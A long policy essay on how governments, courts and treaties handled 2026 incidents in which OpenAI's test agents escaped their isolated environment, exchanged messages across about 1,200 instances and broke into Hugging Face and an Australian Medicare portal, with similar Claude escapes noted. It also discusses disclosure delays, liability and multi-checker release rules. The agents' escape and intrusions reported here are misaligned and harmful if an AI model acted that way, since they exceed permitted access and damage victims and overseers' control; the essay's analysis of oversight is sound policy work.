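OpenAI didn't know about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It discovered the incident while searching billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that this "was not good enough". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, though it is unclear whether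 Altman knew about the breach by then.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for a day and a half. Staff rated the impact as low. The AI Safety Institute heard about it only after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

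Australia's own systems did not detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported Albanese's promise that investigators would look into this failure as well. The first official account was also incomplete. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles described the agents' contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

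Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that a taskforce would consider whether a crime had occurred. The federal police later told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is an odd reason, since the government was the victim and could have reported it. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but without an investigation that is only an opinion. When a reporter asked Albanese about it, he did not answer directly. OpenAI apologised, and HeadTopics expects it to face no further consequences.

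Australia may treat other companies more harshly. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review, but it did not publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise developers for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Ministers sounded firmer on reporting than the recommendation, which was only to "consider" a mandatory scheme, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

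### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, unlike Services Australia, discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. On 9 July OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's live systems. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

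Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, although its engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the first warning might have come from OpenAI's audit, or might not have come at all.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's account does not attribute the discovery to any of these organisations.

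European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was two days from gaining the power to demand documents from developers and fine them. This may have encouraged the companies to brief it, but it can't be the whole reason the Commission heard so much sooner than the Australian government, because OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare breach.

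The Commission found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. But it isn't clear that the AI Act covers the attack. The Act exempts research, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run its test in isolation, but the agents did not stay isolated. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official thinks it can if a model escapes and affects the European market.

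The official's reading better fits the purpose of the exception, which exists because people outside the laboratory can get hurt. But a court might not count an accident as a real-world test if the company never planned to run one. The Commission has so far found no breach and imposed no penalty. Bloomberg adds that opening formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

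OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so American authorities can investigate without applying their laws abroad. The Federal Trade Commission was already looking into OpenAI and other developers. But American investigators have no particular reason to check whether a small foreign agency also had an intruder.

### Who had to tell Australia?

Probably no one had a legal duty to disclose the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents like this. Data breach laws don't change that, because they mostly cover personal information and place the duty on the organisation that holds it. Here that would have been Services Australia, which didn't know about the incident.

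California's SB 53 wouldn't have helped much either. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the developer reports to the state's emergency office, not to the victim. If the law had covered the breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia got its email. New York's 72-hour limit, which starts in 2027, would have required one by 15 August. Both limits run from when the company discovers the incident, so only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

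OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 specialised chips. This is a serious effort, but a government that wants to know whether its systems appear in those records has to trust OpenAI's answer.

Aviation has a better arrangement because an international convention settles in advance who leads a crash investigation and who may take part. If an American-built airliner crashes in Australia, Australian investigators lead the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may join it. By contrast, after the Medicare breach, Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local staff and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for the following week. METR's investigation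 of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### Which court, and which law?

Jurisdiction over the Medicare breach is less of a problem than it might seem, because the victim was an Australian government agency and Australia's computer crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, agrees with Maas that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. Some laws have gaps, such as old definitions of a ship that assume a crew, but legislatures can fill them without rethinking the whole system.

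Intent is the main difficulty. The Australian offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. The agent isn't a legal person, and no employee seems to have intended it to break in. Prosecutors could try to show that OpenAI's corporate culture encouraged or tolerated such behaviour, but that would be hard to prove from one research task.

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence avoids this problem. A company would be guilty if it developed a model that caused harm and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

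What counts as reasonable would depend partly on what the company already knew. In June OpenAI might have argued that it couldn't have expected a research assistant to break into a statistics portal, though the traffic its engineers saw in May would have weakened that defence. No frontier developer could plausibly argue that after September. The offence could therefore be much more useful against the next company than against OpenAI. Legislatures don't usually apply new crimes to past conduct, so it would probably cover only later cases anyway.

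A country that fines a foreign AI developer may be unable to collect the money. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for damages, but they generally won't collect another country's fines. An American developer with staff and customers in Australia would probably pay an Australian fine to keep its business there, but one with neither could ignore it, even though its AI agents could still reach Australian computers.

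Some Australian security agencies would like frontier companies to train models in the country, to give the government "access and influence" over them. This would bring more of the developers' people and equipment under Australian law. But OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that Australia would have to change its copyright rules to attract that investment. The government refused them an exemption and told them to negotiate licences with rights holders. A country that wants more jurisdiction over developers may therefore have to weaken protections it would rather keep, such as copyright.

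### When does a state answer for its companies?

Australia could also have complained to the United States, but it wouldn't have had much of a case under international law. The usual rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, make a state responsible for its own officials and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also become responsible by adopting someone's conduct as its own. The US government did none of these things with OpenAI's agent.

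A state can be at fault for failing to stop others. In a 1949 case about mines in the Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The rule covers only what a state knows about. In June OpenAI hadn't noticed the Medicare breach, so it is hard to see how the US government could have known about it.

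States also disagree about how this duty applies to computers. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a similar principle, but only as a voluntary norm. Some governments and scholars think a binding duty exists anyway. Even they would have to decide whether it is enough for a state to investigate when another country complains, or whether it must supervise its developers in advance.

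The events of 2026 make it harder for Washington to plead ignorance next time, because it now knows that American companies' AI agents have repeatedly broken into other people's systems during tests. Another government could argue that this general knowledge is enough to trigger a duty to supervise them. Washington would reply that the duty arises only if it knows about a particular attack. No court has settled the question for AI, and the International Court of Justice cannot hear such a case against the United States without its consent.

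Governments have accepted much heavier duties in space. A 1967 treaty makes states responsible for their private companies' activities there, and a 1972 treaty requires a country that launches a satellite to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. If a similar rule applied to AI agents, Australia could have claimed the cost of repairing its portal from the United States. That would have given the US government a good reason to inspect OpenAI's tests before another government was harmed. However, it might have refused to sign such a treaty, with good reason, because it would be taking on the risks of an industry that largely governs itself.

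### What governments have agreed

Instead of one framework, AI has a regime complex, a set of overlapping international rules and bodies with no agreed hierarchy among them.

| Instrument or body | Legal force | What it could do after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force | Require them to provide remedies for human rights violations, with broad exceptions |
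| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Not binding | Give governments a text to appeal to |
| UN scientific panel | None over states or companies | Assess evidence and publish it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | Let governments discuss it |
| AI summits | Not binding | Produce declarations and company pledges |
| US–China dialogue | No published binding duties | Let the two governments exchange warnings |

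The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified, so it is not bound to carry out the treaty.

Ratification wouldn't have settled either incident. The convention generally exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each state may apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which gives governments wide discretion. States report to a conference of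 the parties, which can't impose fines.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. In it, governments "commit" to act themselves but only "call on" technology companies to do so. Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments had neither the will nor the money for anything more ambitious that year.

The Compact led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September. The panel warned that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. It took ten weeks, which is fast for a UN body, and gave governments without their own experts an account they could use. But three days after the brief came out, Australians learned about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for over a month and was not obliged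 to report to the panel.

The summits have produced broader agreement on paper. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 60 signed another in Paris in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that the major powers increasingly opt out of such texts. It also says that fewer governments are signing them, although more signed in Paris than at Bletchley. Still, the American refusal matters more than the extra signatures. Chesterman adds that many attendees saw the Paris meeting as more of a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

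The United States and China also began talking directly. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacks a power grid in the other and the first country's government needs to explain quickly that it was an accident. Australia gains nothing from the channel because it isn't part of it.

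### Who is outside the agreements

In 2024 the UN's advisory body looked at seven major international AI initiatives, including the Bletchley declaration and the OECD's principles. Only the G7 members had joined all of them. The advisory body found that 118 states, about 61 percent of the UN's 193 members, had joined none, although Chesterman gives the number as "fully a hundred".

The count is a better measure of who gets to write the rules than of who is protected. Most of the countries left out were poorer ones, but most of the seven initiatives aren't binding, and one of them, the G7's, was never open to most countries. Australia had taken part in nearly all the others and still got its warning through a public inbox. The count also predates the Compact, which the whole General Assembly adopted. If the UN counted again, fewer countries would be completely outside, but the newly included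 countries would be no better able to make a developer answer their questions.

### Why the United States and China resist inspection

A treaty limiting dangerous AI would need a way to check that each side was complying. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept limits on its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights (the trained parameters) and training processes.

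Washington can regulate OpenAI without a treaty, but it can't regulate a developer in Beijing, so it would gain from an agreement that covered Chinese developers. It resists such an agreement mainly because it thinks it is ahead. A limit that held both countries where they are might preserve that lead, but the United States would lose it if China cheated undetected. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he accepts that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and he thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely.

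Each side would therefore need strong inspections before it could trust the other, but each also fears them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites from 1987. Counting missiles didn't give those inspectors the weapons, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, and one who studies how a company trained it may learn how to build a better one. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use instead, which would reveal less of the technology but also less about whether the training was safe.

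Secrecy over weights can't explain everything, because several Chinese developers publish theirs. But these developers still keep their training methods and data secret, along with any models they reserve for internal or military use. American developers also worry about revealing trade secrets, even to evaluators they choose themselves.

Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than working together. Chesterman makes a similar argument, noting that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war. As an exception, he cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments agreed to before the worst damage had occurred. The incidents of 2026 were alarming, but officials in Canberra could fairly call the direct damage minor. If Chatham House is right, the incidents were probably too small to do much for cooperation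 between Washington and Beijing.

### Is it better not to wait for a treaty?

Many people who work on AI policy would say a treaty is the wrong goal. Courts and national regulators already exist and companies can make promises now, while a treaty might take ten years and still contain only what the least willing government would accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some historical support for this view. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

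The Australian response also supports the reply. The government accepted 18 recommendations 47 days after telling the public about the breach. No international body could have written a reporting law for Australia in that time. The Commission's information requests also came well before any treaty could have been negotiated.

Voluntary action helped even more. OpenAI searched its own records, found the Medicare breach and reported it, although no law clearly required it to do any of this. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days. But despite its good intentions, OpenAI reported the breach only after a 29-day delay, and it sent the email to the wrong place. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed five days after Albanese's announcement, wouldn't have fixed this, since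 none of its four layers requires a company to warn a foreign victim.

Liability law works less well in the Medicare case. Victims can't sue over an injury they don't know about, and the Australian government knew only because OpenAI told it. The government's losses were also small, mainly staff time and the cost of replacing an old portal. OpenAI spends $1 million every two days searching its records, so a court award of that size would hardly, by itself, change how it runs its tests.

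Hugging Face would be a much better claimant. It noticed the attack, has a detailed record of what the agents did, and is in the same country as the company that ran them. It would still face two obstacles, because the main American computer fraud law requires intentional access and negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. But these are ordinary legal questions that an American judge could decide without a treaty.

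The threat of liability can also make companies less willing to report breaches, because a prompt report may give the victim her best evidence. Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, apparently to address this problem. Too much protection would let a careless company avoid punishment simply by reporting, so the government would do better to reduce the penalty for a reported breach than to remove it, and to punish concealment more heavily than the breach itself.

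Domestic law and voluntary promises take effect sooner than an international agreement, and it would be foolish to delay them while diplomats negotiate. They work best when the victim can see the harm and the developer is within legal reach, and badly when only the developer knows about the harm. A duty to warn across borders would help most in that second case.

A duty to notify other states of accidents doesn't need the inspections that the United States and China reject, and states have agreed on one quickly before. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union at first said nothing, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring a state that has a nuclear accident to notify other states that might be affected, and it came into force the following month.

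Chernobyl was a far greater shock than anything AI agents did in 2026, so governments may well take longer this time. A nuclear accident is also easier to define than an AI incident, and governments already closely supervise the companies that own most reactors. An AI version would need domestic laws requiring developers to report to their own governments, and an agreed threshold so that officials don't get thousands of warnings about harmless mistakes. Each country would also have to name an office that reads its messages at night and at weekends. With such an office and a 72-hour limit, Australia could have taken its portal offline in mid-August, about a month before it did.

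## Does spreading decisions over many centres make control stronger or weaker?

The Medicare breach involved a company, a government agency, the police and several ministers, and nobody had settled in advance who had to tell whom. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether dividing responsibility in this way is a weakness. Polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres make decisions, can work better than a single authority, but only under certain conditions. For frontier AI, the effect depends largely on whether spreading decisions lets several independent bodies each block a dangerous release, which strengthens control, or lets several developers each make such a release, which weakens it.

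### Smog and police patrols

In the 1950s, American reformers complained that big cities had too many governments. One urban area might contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts with overlapping duties, and the reformers wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that nobody could know in advance whether the resulting single government, which they nicknamed "Gargantua", would do better. They defined a polycentric system as one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Whether the centres also work together as a system is a question of fact that depends on how they compete, cooperate and settle disputes.

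After the city of Lakewood was founded in 1954, new cities in Los Angeles County bought services from outside instead of producing everything themselves. The county sold policing at a set price per patrol car, which covered continuous duty and support services. A city could also produce a service itself or hire private firms for jobs such as street sweeping. A small city could therefore decide how much policing it wanted and still benefit from the size of the county's force.

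Smog was harder to control. Pasadena suffered badly from it but had no power over the air in the rest of southern California, so the counties and then the state had to step in. Towns also had little reason to act alone. Strict pollution rules would put a town's own firms at a disadvantage, and each town could excuse its inaction by saying that its neighbours weren't acting either. Frontier AI developers give much the same reason for not pausing alone.

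The right size for a decision-making body depends on how far its effects reach. Ostrom and colleagues compared the people a decision affects with the people whose interests the decision-makers consider. Ideally these are the same people, but when a city discharges its sewage downstream, the people living there are affected and have no say. Releasing a frontier model is similar, except that the people affected may live anywhere in the world.

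### When many centres work well

Critics called the 1961 article a market model or a defence of the status quo. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, replied that he and his co-authors had never assumed that every polycentric system was efficient. He restated their three conditions for efficiency: the size of each government must suit the reach of the services it provides, governments must be able to cooperate when they would all gain, and they must have some way to resolve conflicts.

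Ostrom then admitted that the article had seriously neglected shared rules. He took the idea that such rules are necessary from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described independent people adjusting to one another within a general system of rules. Buyers and sellers do this in a market, but only because courts enforce their contracts. Someone needs a reason to enforce the rules, which must also bind the enforcers. Ostrom found his solution in the American constitution, which gives several bodies vetoes over one another so that none dominates.

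Polycentric government therefore differs from decentralised government, in which the centre hands out some authority and can presumably take it back. In a polycentric system, the centre never had all the authority. Ostrom also warned that something resembling a polycentric system can arise because a hierarchy has failed. Subordinates tell their superiors what they want to hear, the superiors lose control, and people make their own arrangements, so having many decision-makers doesn't prove that anyone designed the system well.

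Elinor Ostrom extended the idea of polycentric decision-making from cities to groundwater, irrigation, pastures, forests and fisheries in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* and other works. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities. They found no case in which a large, centralised department did better across their measures than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But crime laboratories and radio communications worked more efficiently when only a few organisations in a metropolitan area provided them, so the best number of centres can differ even between parts of the same service.

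Her work on shared resources found that users can manage a resource without a government or private owner in charge, contrary to the common view that they will ruin it. In laboratory experiments, anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much, but they took less once they could talk, even though nobody enforced their promises. Groups that had managed a resource for generations usually also had rules that members helped write, monitors who answered to the members, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes.

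In 2010 she applied this thinking to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries could usefully act before a global treaty. She also listed ways such efforts go wrong, and these three have counterparts in AI: polluters can move elsewhere, some people benefit from others' efforts without contributing, and weak certifiers approve reductions that never happened.

Farmers who share an irrigation canal can see who takes too much water, and they suffer themselves if the canal fails. AI developers lack these advantages, and much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on strangers. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles inside companies that use AI agents. The principles probably fit better there, since a company knows who its members are and can change the rules for both its staff and its software.

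The conditions from this research can be turned into questions about frontier AI.

| Condition | Example from cities or shared resources | Question for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable scale | Smog needs a regional body | Do the people a release could harm have a say in it? |
| Cooperation | Fire departments help one another with big fires | Do developers and governments help one another when they would all gain? |
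| Conflict resolution | Courts settle disputes over groundwater | Can someone settle a dispute in time to matter? |
| Shared rules | Contract law binds every buyer and seller | Do the same basic duties bind every developer? |
| Information | Residents compare the services of nearby towns | Can outsiders check a developer's claims with evidence it doesn't control? |
| Accountability | Monitors answer to the people who use the canal | Can the people affected impose a consequence? |
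| Separate vetoes | No single body controls the others | Can more than one body block the same release? |

### Is fragmentation good enough?

Suppose three countries each test a new model before it goes on sale. If they share their results, and a warning in one leads the other two to re-examine the model, they form a polycentric system even though their laws differ. If they keep the results to themselves and the developer launches wherever the test is easiest, the system is merely fragmented.

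The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that hopes of a single global framework gave way in 2025 to incompatible rules in the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries. It also argues that companies that learn to work with these rules will shape AI's future, and that governance will increasingly develop where people use the technology, such as in hospitals, city governments and credit decisions.

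This is a good argument for local rules on local uses. If Ohio lets banks use a model to screen loans and the model treats applicants unfairly, most of the harm stays in Ohio, and other states can learn from the mistake. But the article is about adopting AI and sets aside chips and data centres. Its reasoning doesn't extend to releasing a model that can break into computers anywhere, because the harm, like smog, can spread across state lines.

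Matthijs Maas is also fairly hopeful about having many institutions. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he studies regime complexes such as the overlapping bodies that now deal with AI. According to Chesterman, Maas thinks this arrangement leaves room for experiments, lets institutions learn from one another and reflects a diverse world. Maas offers ways to judge whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but he doesn't recommend one blueprint because AI, the law and international politics will keep changing.

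Chesterman admires much of Maas's book but objects that institutional design can't be separated from the question of who holds power. Maas often writes about what "we" should do (Chesterman counted more than 400 uses of the word), but "we" includes Australia, the United States and OpenAI, which have very different powers and little reason to use them for a common end. The most important chokepoints, from computing power to the release of models, belong to a few companies in a few countries, "controlled by a handful of men". Chesterman cites American chip controls as proof that governments can still do a great deal, but adds that the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule shows how much depends on who is in office.

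Maas could rightly reply that institutions change who has power, since a law that gives auditors access to a laboratory takes some control away from the company. But someone with power has to pass that law first. The history of water in Los Angeles mostly supports Chesterman. The city built the area's first big aqueduct and made neighbouring communities join the city if they wanted the water. Enough of them resisted to block further projects. When southern California later wanted water from the Colorado River, Los Angeles therefore had to negotiate, and the communities created a joint water district. This better institution came after the neighbours had shown that they could refuse the city's terms. Most countries can't yet refuse a frontier developer's terms in a way that does it much harm.

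*The Digital Gorilla* tries to map this kind of power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. Each can have five kinds of power:

- economic power over money, jobs and resources;
- epistemic power over data and what counts as fact;
- narrative power over how people interpret those facts;
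- authoritative power, which rests on others accepting a right to decide;
- physical power, including force and control of infrastructure.

Every actor can check the others. A government can ban an AI system, its developer can limit what it does, and people can refuse to use it. The three researchers count an AI system as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. They don't claim that such a system is conscious or should have rights.

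They want some powers spread out and others held centrally. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. Central bodies could demand evidence, and the law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that too much distribution can start a race to the bottom, while too much centralisation creates a single point of failure. They also worry about "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

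The five kinds of power help identify imbalances that a list of legal powers would miss. A developer that runs all the tests on its own model has epistemic power over its regulator, even if the regulator could ban the model. The four categories of actor are less useful because they hide many of the differences that matter to Chesterman. Google and a rural clinic are both enterprises, and the United States and Peru are both states. Calling an AI system an actor could also help a company shift the blame to its software. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave for later research the question of who should be liable.

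### Three checkers and six developers

What each centre can do matters, as examples with invented percentages show. Suppose three outside bodies check every model before its release, and any one of them can block it. Each catches 70 percent of dangerous releases and misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more or less likely, 2.7 percent of dangerous releases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three.

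If all three checkers rely on the developer's test results, they will tend to miss the same danger when those results don't show it. In the extreme case, they always make the same mistakes, and 30 percent of dangerous releases get through, the same as with one checker.

Partial overlap is more realistic but still a serious problem. Suppose the developer's data contain no sign of the danger in 20 percent of dangerous releases. In the other 80 percent, each checker independently spots the danger 87.5 percent of the time, so each still catches 70 percent of dangerous releases overall. Together they miss about 20.2 percent. Adding ten more checkers with the same data could not bring this below 20 percent. But adding one checker with its own source of evidence, which catches 70 percent of the cases the others miss, would bring it down to about 6 percent.

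The police studies suggest that a few well-equipped laboratories could test models more cheaply than many small ones. That may well be right, but if every regulator used the same laboratory, they would all miss the problems it missed.

More vetoes also mean more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless releases, all three will approve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, of those releases, and the other 27.1 percent will be blocked. Requiring more than one objection to block a release lowers this figure but lets more dangerous models through.

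| Rule, with independent checkers | Dangerous releases that get through | Harmless releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how much harm the dangerous releases would do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous. Compared with requiring two objections, letting any one checker block a release stops about nine more dangerous releases and holds up about 231 more harmless ones. That is roughly 24 harmless releases held up for each dangerous one stopped, which is far too many if the danger is embarrassing chatbot answers. It could be well worth it if the danger is a model that helps people make biological weapons, especially if a block means a few weeks of extra testing rather than a permanent ban.

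Spreading the power to release models makes control weaker. Suppose six developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can release its model alone, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 47 percent, nearly five times the risk with a single developer.

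When each member of a group can take an action alone, the member with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when nobody is selfish or careless. If six honest estimates of a model's safety follow a bell curve centred on the truth, the most optimistic will be about 1.27 standard deviations too high on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should take into account that others with the same choice have held back. Checkers who can each block a release have the same problem, because the most pessimistic of them decides. Three fairly accurate checkers can therefore stop 27 percent of harmless models.

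Independent judgement therefore makes a dangerous release less likely when anyone can block it, but more likely when anyone can release a model alone. If the six developers all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk of a dangerous release would fall from 47 percent back to 10 percent. Real developers' mistakes partly overlap, because they use similar methods and hire one another's staff. Developers also react to each other, so once one company has released a dangerous model, the others can argue that their own models add little extra risk.

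Suppose instead that nobody could release a model unless at least four of the six developers thought it safe. If their errors were independent, the chance of four or more being wrong about the same model would be only about 0.13 percent. But any developer could call a rival's model dangerous to protect its own sales. Outside checkers avoid that conflict of interest. If the three from the first example had to clear every release, the chance of at least one dangerous model getting out would fall from 47 percent to about 1.6 percent, or to about 17 percent if the checkers shared all their blind spots.

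### How today's arrangement measures up

Decisions about frontier AI made in one country often affect people in others. Nobody in Australia had any say in how OpenAI ran the test that led to the Medicare breach, and customers in allied countries had none in Washington's June order to Anthropic. The EU is large enough to make demands of developers that sell there, but few other governments are. The problem is smaller when banks and hospitals use AI, because a local regulator can usually deal with the organisation that makes the decision.

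Cooperation between centres is more encouraging. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records, which is how one centre should respond to news from another. Cooperation is much harder when it would make a company fall behind its competitors.

Courts in the United States can settle some conflicts, though the D.C. Circuit ruled only after the military had replaced Claude. The southern Californian cities that fought over groundwater were all subject to the same state courts. Australia and OpenAI have no shared court to settle a dispute about what a developer owes a foreign government, and neither do the United States and China.

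Developers share many ordinary rules, such as contract law and laws against hacking, but far fewer rules about when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly set their own thresholds for that, and the binding duties differ between the EU, China and the American states. By Polanyi's standard, the system is only partly polycentric.

Outsiders have more information than they did a year ago, but most of it still comes from the developers or depends on their permission, so several reviewers can easily have the same blind spots. The UK's AI Security Institute got more independent evidence by running its own simulations with GPT-6 Astra, but it still depended on OpenAI for the model. Hugging Face had the most independent evidence because it found the attack in its own records. Washington's unpublished testing framework is little help to other governments, which can't check its methods or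 build on them.

Accountability is weaker still, because the people most likely to suffer from a dangerous model often can't impose any consequence on the company that released it. The successful groups Elinor Ostrom studied had monitors who answered to the people using the shared resource, whereas an auditor under the White House Accord reports to the developer's board.

The US, China and the EU can each block a model in some circumstances, but each mainly controls access to its own market. If the European Commission blocked a model in Europe, the developer could still sell it in America, and someone there could still use it to attack European computers. For most releases, therefore, no second outside body can stop what the first one missed.

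The US executive branch comes closest to dominating the other centres in decisions about closed American models. It took Fable 5 off the market and then let Anthropic restore it on negotiated conditions, which is closer to decentralisation than to polycentric government. But it has no similar power over a Chinese developer's open-weight models.

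## Who should have the final say?

Nobody outside a frontier developer can reliably stop a dangerous release today, and reformers disagree about who should have that power. Some would give it to the state, and others to an international inspectorate or a supervisor inside each laboratory. Still others would leave it with the companies but check their work more closely. Several proposals are less strict than they sound, because they would let outsiders examine a model but not stop its release.

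### Public ownership

Supporters of nationalisation argue that voters, through their government, should control a technology this powerful. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to "oligarchs". By his account, Anthropic thinks regulators should block a model if it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he reads as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, because a developer whose model killed 20 people could still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should suggest the number.

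*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the US government take over the two companies only if investors give up on them. Congress would then oversee their research as it oversees the national laboratories, and their data centres would become public utilities. The models would be open, and OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer duplicate each other's training runs to impress investors.

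Investors have not given up on Anthropic. Its shares traded at about $99 on 30 November, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), up from an offer price of $83. That valued the company at roughly $1.8 trillion, about nine times the research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages.

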